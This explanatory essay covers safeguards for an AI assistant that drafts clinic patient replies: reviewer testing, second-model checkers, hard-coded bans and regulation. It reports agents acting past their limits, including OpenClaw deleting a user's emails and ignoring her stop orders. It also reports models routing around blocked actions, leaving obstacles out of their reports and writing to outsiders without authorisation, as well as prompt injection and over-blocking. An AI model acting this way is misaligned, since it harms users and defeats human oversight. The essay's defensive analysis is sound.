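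Another remedy is to highlight the facts in a draft that are most likely to be wrong. The closest evidence is from *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It reports that showing people an explanation for an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more to the software when its output is harder to check. These findings suggest that a highlight should make checking easier and leave out any argument that the draft is right. For example, the nurse should see the recorded dose and its entry date next to "5 mg".

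Highlights would have helped with only some of the errors in Biro and colleagues' test. Ordinary code could have compared the misspelt drug name with the patient's medication list, and a date beside the vaccine advice might have shown that it was old. But highlights can't mark an omission, such as the draft's failure to mention a blood clot. They might even make omissions harder to notice if reviewers assume that text without highlights has been checked.

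To catch omissions, the clinic could show the nurse the patient's message and have her choose an urgency level before the draft appears. If her choice differed from the assistant's, the gate would hold the draft. This would take a few seconds per message and get her opinion before the draft could influence it. The remedy is plausible, but the clinic would have to test it.

The clinic could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting faulty drafts among the real ones and counting how many they pass, much as Biro and colleagues did. Reading ten planted drafts a week would take staff half an hour. One week's result would be nearly useless, since four misses out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. After ten weeks and 100 planted drafts, 40 misses would put the rate between about 30% and 50%.

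The planted drafts should include both omissions and wrong facts, counted separately, because a nurse who spots every misspelt drug name may still overlook a missing warning. Even then, the clinic measures only how well she catches the kinds of error that were planted.

A planted draft might also reach a real patient. To prevent this, the gate should block planted drafts after the reviewer presses Send, and each should belong to an invented patient whose only address is a mailbox that the clinic owns. If the block fails, the letter will go to that mailbox. Staff should know that the clinic plants drafts, but not which ones. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will probably protect themselves by rejecting good drafts too, and patients will wait longer for replies.

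### A second AI checker

The clinic could also have another model check all 1,000 drafts, since a model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift.

Anthropic built a checker of this kind for Claude Code's Auto mode, where it replaces most approval requests. In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked well under 1% of ordinary actions but let through about one in six of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the checker took this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

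Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. The clinic should likewise give its checker the patient's message, the relevant parts of the record and the draft, but not the assistant's explanation of the draft.

If the checker misses one faulty draft in six and the nurse misses two-thirds of those, one in nine gets through. But Anthropic tested its checker on programming actions, so its miss rate for letters could be very different. The estimate also assumes that the nurse is as likely to catch errors the checker missed as any others, and that she reads as carefully as she did before the checker was added. If she assumes that checked drafts are fine and stops reading them, one faulty draft in six gets through.

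In what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, each member of a group does less because somebody else could do the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents behave similarly. In one task, they asked a single agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

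With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on this task.

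Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every programming agent its own reviewer, having the agents review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either.

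Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any part of it, helped most. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety requirements document, the gain was 32 points. The document seems to have worked differently, since it made the agents more cautious without making them test more.

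Checking drafts is a different job from building software, and the scores partly reflect how the agents traded safety against cost. All the models were Claude, and in a second programming task, on recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and the lack of testing explained less of them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each added checker makes a system safer.

In the clinic, an assistant, a checker, a nurse and a doctor might all handle the same letter, and each could leave the chest-pain question to the others. One checker should see the whole case and have the power to hold the letter. One named person should be responsible for how many faulty letters get past all four. That person should measure this by putting the planted drafts through the whole chain, because the nurse may read a draft differently once she knows a machine has read it first.

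## Fixed restrictions on sensitive categories

Nurses and AI checkers both let some faulty drafts through, so an organisation may decide that its assistant should never reply alone on a few subjects, such as self-harm, however high its confidence. It can enforce this with a hard-coded restriction, a rule in ordinary program code that the language model cannot override. In the clinic, the send gate would block any reply the assistant wrote to a message labelled as self-harm.

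### Code, prompts, training and settings

A developer can ban a sensitive category through a fixed restriction, an instruction in the prompt, the model's training, or a setting. These four methods may look identical until something goes wrong.

| Form of the ban | Where it is | How the clinic could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded restriction | The send gate's program | A programmer changes the program, or the assistant finds another way to send |
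| Instruction in the prompt | Text that the model reads during a task | The text drops out of what the model can read, or another instruction outweighs it |
| Trained tendency | The model itself | The vendor replaces the model with one that behaves differently |
| User setting | A switch in the product | Somebody turns it off |

Claude's request for approval before each email is a user setting, even if code enforces it while it is on.

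Trained tendencies can change with every update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes a test on difficult conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.4 avoided disallowed output in 98.7% of them, GPT-5.5 in 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94.5%. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. If a clinic had tested its assistant on GPT-5.4 and then accepted the next update, its failure rate on this test would have risen from 1.3% to 8.3%.

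Vendors catch some regressions before release. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily when a task gets hard.

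### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, a rule that existed only in a prompt failed for Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

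Her real inbox was much larger, and the session grew too long for the model to read at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier part to make room, a step called compaction. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails. Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 p.m. and sent two more orders to stop by 6:03, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

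The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the explanation to Yue herself. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

OpenClaw deleted messages, and mail programs usually keep deleted mail for a while. If the agent had been answering mail when it lost the same instruction, it could have sent hundreds of replies that could not be retrieved.

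A restriction in code would have survived compaction. If OpenClaw had had read-only access to the mailbox, or if its delete function had required an approval that only a button on Yue's phone could create, the agent would still have lost her instruction, but its attempts to delete email would have failed. Her orders to stop had the same weakness as the original rule because they were also text for the model to read. A kill switch that ordinary code checks before each action doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

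The agent later apologised and said it had saved her rule as a "hard rule" in a file called MEMORY.md. Saving the rule outside the conversation makes it harder to lose, but it is still an instruction that the model has to read and follow.

The trial was also misleading because the small inbox apparently never held enough mail to cause the fault. If the clinic's assistant will run for months, a 14-day trial should include at least one session with more text than fits in the model's context window.

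### Why put a rule in code

The gate's program always gives the same answer for the same label and settings, so the clinic can test the ban by sending one labelled message down each branch. Testing an instruction takes far longer and proves less. Even if the assistant obeys the instruction in all 1,000 trial runs, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, by the rule of thumb for error-free trials, and it could be higher in situations the trials didn't cover.

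Code also can't be persuaded. A patient who writes "my doctor has already approved this, so just answer" may convince a model, but can't change what the gate blocks. This advantage is shrinking as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of dots, the company's always-on agents, which can work through email and text messages. An attacking AI sent them 166 malicious emails in each of 100 test runs, trying to make them disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None succeeded, which puts the failure rate below about 3% per run.

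Losing track of a task's limits looks like a harder problem. In another test, dots handled a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without announcement. OpenAI found moderate violations of those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. It found no severe violations. One of OpenAI's examples is carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which in a clinic could put one patient's diagnosis in another patient's letter. In a separate test where permissions were changed explicitly, the agents respected the change in all 17 cases. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that limits should be stated explicitly, and code is one place to state them.

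A model that can't override a restriction may still try to get around it. OpenAI tested what its models did when an obstacle such as an access error blocked their work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried another route in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards. If the clinic's ban covers only email, a blocked assistant could put the same text in a calendar invitation, which also lands in the patient's inbox. The ban has to cover every tool that reaches outsiders, and the assistant shouldn't have the password to the mail account.

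The gate should also report its own refusals to staff, because the assistant might not mention them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

### Recognising the category

The gate can enforce a ban perfectly and still apply it to the wrong messages, because some earlier step has to decide which messages are about self-harm. If that step crashes, the gate's fail-closed or fail-open setting applies. A few categories need no judgement, such as abnormal results, which the laboratory marks in a separate field, and a patient's age, which follows from the date of birth. Self-harm and legal threats do need judgement because they appear only in what people write.

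The simplest detector is a word list. A list containing "kill", "die" and "suicide" flags "this headache is killing me" but misses "I don't see the point of carrying on". It also misses a patient who writes that she has been saving up her tablets, and the assistant may label her message a routine renewal because it mentions tablets. A language model handles paraphrases better, but using one as the detector brings back the unreliable judgement that the ban was supposed to remove.

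Three detectors tested by 2026 show how widely over-blocking can vary:

| Detector | Harmless items blocked or flagged | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| The cautious classifier in Basu and colleagues' Medicaid study | About 72% | 14.5% |
| Anthropic's checker for its programming agent | Well under 1% | About 17% |
| OpenAI's safeguards against high-risk hacking, in dots | Not reported | 12.5% |

The detectors' miss rates were similar and their false alarm rates differed widely, though they looked for very different things and the tests aren't comparable. An AI agent's overreaching command is probably easier to tell from a normal one than a worried patient's text message is from one that signals danger. The clinic's messages resemble the Medicaid ones, so it should expect many false alarms if it wants to miss few cases.

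Fixed rules also go out of date, as the thyroid reminder in Boston did. A word list from 2015 wouldn't contain "unalive", which some people now write instead of "kill", partly to get past filters on social media. OpenAI says it keeps its rules on confirmation in text that the model reads partly so that it can update them quickly. The clinic can get some of that flexibility by keeping the ban in code and the list of terms in a separate file. It then needs somebody to review the file every few months, and a gate that holds messages if the file is missing.

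### A ban that strands the message

A ban on automated replies can work as intended and still leave an urgent message unanswered. For example, a patient writes at two on a Saturday morning that she has been saving up her tablets and doesn't want to wake up. The detector labels her message correctly and the gate blocks the assistant's reply, so the message waits until a nurse comes back on Monday.

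A complete rule therefore specifies a category, a forbidden action, a required alternative and a time limit. Without the alternative and the time limit, the rule keeps the clinic from sending a bad reply but does nothing for the patient.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Developers had traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse. OpenAI argued in 2025 that this approach was brittle when a user's intentions were unclear, and began training for "safe completions", which give as much help as safety allows. Its safeguards against hacking for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI concedes that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry with a less capable model.

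The alternative also determines how much harm over-blocking does. Suppose that two of the clinic's 1,000 weekly messages concern self-harm and that the detector wrongly flags 3% of the others, or about 30. If the gate silently drops the reply to every flagged message, about 30 patients a week get no answer because of false alarms. If a nurse reads each flagged message within ten minutes, the false alarms take up 90 minutes of her week, or about three minutes each. With a good alternative, the clinic can accept more false alarms and use a broader detector that misses fewer people.

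Here are four such rules for the clinic. The times are invented, and its clinicians and lawyers would have to set real ones.

| Category | Forbidden action | Required alternative | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm.** The message mentions suicide, self-injury, an overdose or saving up medicine | Sending the patient text that the model wrote, or closing the case | Send a fixed notice with a crisis number, and alert the clinician on duty, who telephones her | One minute for the notice. Ten minutes for the clinician, then the next person on the rota |
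| **Legal threats.** The message mentions a lawyer, a claim or a complaint to a regulator | Sending a reply that admits, denies or offers anything, or deleting related records | Send a fixed receipt, pass the message to a manager, and pass any medical question to a nurse | One working day for the manager. The usual limit for the medical question |
| **Abnormal results.** The laboratory's flag is set, or the flag is missing | Sending the result, an interpretation or an all-clear | A clinician reads the result and telephones the patient | One hour if critical, then a fixed notice to seek care. Otherwise two working days, then repeated alarms |
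| **Children.** The patient is under 18 or has no date of birth on file, or an adult writes about a child | Writing to an adult who isn't recorded as a guardian, or telling a parent something the child may legally keep private | Reception confirms who should get the letter. Any sign of harm goes to the person responsible for child protection | One working day, or one hour if there is any sign of harm |

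The self-harm rule forbids model-written text but allows an automatic reply. Clinicians can write this reply in advance and check every word: "Nobody has read your message yet. If you might hurt yourself, call or text 988 now." Since any detector will miss some patients, the clinic should put the crisis line number (988 in the US) in every acknowledgement it sends. This also protects privacy, because if only flagged patients got the number, a relative who saw it on the screen could guess what the message had been about.

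Legal threats are dangerous mainly because of what else the message may contain. "If you ignore my chest pain again, I'm calling a lawyer" matches the legal category, but if the gate only forwarded it to a manager, the report of chest pain could wait until the next working day. When a message falls into two categories, the gate should apply both sets of prohibitions, carry out both alternatives and use the shorter time limit for anything medical.

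For abnormal results, the ban on automatic sending can do harm by causing delay. Under the invented loss figures for the message telling a patient to go to hospital tonight, reviewing a draft that is 90% likely to be right adds an expected loss of 45 from delay alone. Review is better than automatic sending only if somebody acts fast enough to cut that loss below 7. If the clinic has nobody on call at night, the fixed notice should go out at once.

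The rule about children may stop applying to a letter between drafting and sending. A letter drafted for a 17-year-old on Friday may go out on Monday, after she turns 18, when her parents may no longer have any right to read it. The gate should therefore calculate her age when it releases the letter.

### Allowlists and blocklists

The four rules form a blocklist, which stops only what someone thought to list. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to confirm to her employer that she was ill last week. None of the four categories covers that request, so the gate would let the assistant disclose information about her health.

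An allowlist instead holds every message that doesn't fit a permitted type. The clinic might permit renewal receipts, appointment confirmations and answers about opening hours, so the letter to the employer would be held. If 60% of messages fit a permitted type, staff have to read the other 400 a week, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. The clinic can add types as it gains experience, and each addition is a deliberate decision.

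The category rules are still needed alongside the allowlist, because the request from the patient who is saving up her tablets could pass as a permitted renewal. The gate should check that the type is allowed and then apply the bans.

The system needs a separate list of permitted recipients. Nylas's sample code permits only listed domains, the part of an address after the @ sign. This stops most addresses that a model makes up but, as Nylas acknowledges, not a message to the wrong person at a permitted domain. That gap is serious for a clinic because many patients use Gmail, and permitting gmail.com would permit hundreds of millions of strangers. The clinic needs a list of exact addresses, each matched to a patient.

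For replies, Nylas recommends that the program take the recipient from the message it is answering and ignore any address the model suggests. A sentence hidden in an incoming email, such as "copy your answer to this address", then cannot change where the reply goes.

Some systems have to write to strangers, such as a sales tool, where an allowlist would block much of the legitimate mail. For that case, Nylas advises replacing the domain check with a volume cap, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients. A program that reports security flaws presents the same difficulty, because its operator can't know in advance whose software will turn out to be faulty. The operator could, for instance, allow messages only to the security addresses that projects publish. A person could also approve the first message to each new project, after which the address would join the allowlist. At ten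 minutes each, approving 40 new projects a week would take nearly seven hours. An operator who considers that too much work should reconsider whether the maintainers have time to read the reports.

Even a system that may write to anybody needs a short blocklist for people who have asked it to stop.

### What developers fix in practice

AI companies mostly rely on training and written policies to make their systems ask for confirmation before sending messages. In 2025, OpenAI aimed to have an agent that operated a web browser ask the user before sending an email. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transactions, and required users to watch it work on sensitive sites, including email.

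OpenAI has since given developers more control. With GPT-5.4, they could write their own confirmation policies to suit the risk they would accept. GPT-5.6 follows two layers of policy, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one that developers can change. In OpenAI's tests, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.98 or 0.99 on confirming high-stakes communications and 0.93 or 0.94 on confirming other actions. If those scores are success rates, the models failed to ask properly before one or two of every 100 high-stakes messages.

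For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how much a policy helps. It put models in simulated workplaces with email and messaging. Every task had a safe solution, but ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions made mistakes easy. The table shows the share of runs in which models communicated with outsiders without authorisation.

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
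| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's rate by about a third. Replacing Sol with Astra cut it by 87% without any policy. For a developer who uses an older model, upgrading may lower the rate more than rewriting the instructions. But even with a policy, Astra sometimes wrote to outsiders without permission, and it leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

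OpenAI wrote a stricter policy for dots after testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. The changes fixed the problems in the situations that OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask permission. A second model can also review and block certain actions. In OpenAI's tests, this reviewer was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, which is also where Anthropic's checker tended to fail.

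All of these controls depend on a model reading a text and judging the situation correctly. They reduce the number of bad messages that reach the send gate, so a clinic should use them. But a developer who needs to guarantee that no automatic reply about self-harm goes out still has to block those replies in code.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's law on AI-written patient messages, *California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024), took effect in January 2025. It applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. In a letter or an email, the disclosure goes at the beginning. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are exempt.

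Any message that a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" is also exempt. The law therefore lets clinics choose between labeling a message and having a professional review it. The exemption rests on the assumption that reviewers catch errors, but the doctors in Biro and colleagues' test mostly didn't. A patient who gets a badly reviewed letter has neither the warning nor the instructions for reaching a person. The law firm Sheppard Mullin warns that review could become a rubber stamp and give patients a false sense of security. The Future of Privacy Forum is more optimistic in its *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, and expects the law's human involvement to help avoid "doom loops".

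A send gate should therefore add the disclosure in code unless the record shows that somebody with the right licence reviewed the message. A receptionist's approval doesn't count. If a reviewer misses the deadline and the gate sends the model's text anyway, the disclosure has to go with it.

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, goes further by forbidding licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. It may also send appointment reminders and draft messages about logistics. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

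The self-harm rule may conflict with the Act, which also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". A classifier that looks for suicidal patients seems to do that. The ban could be read more narrowly, to let software look for explicit words but not infer how somebody feels, but the Act doesn't make that distinction. A therapist's office could avoid the problem by having a person read every incoming message and putting the crisis number in every acknowledgement. A plain acknowledgement is safer than a warm one, because the Act counts reassurance or empathy in response to distress as therapeutic communication. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits may not apply to a doctor at the invented clinic, although its general ban on unlicensed therapy applies to everyone.

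In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions rather than messages. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data.

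An appointment reminder is hardly a decision of that kind. A letter refusing treatment may announce one, and a system that drops a request for urgent care may have made one without sending anything. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a triage label could count if nurses nearly always follow it. Guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, not token, so having a nurse approve every draft unread would not exempt the clinic from Article 22.

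Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says an early compromise text among member states appeared to remove that change. The member states agreed their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final text.
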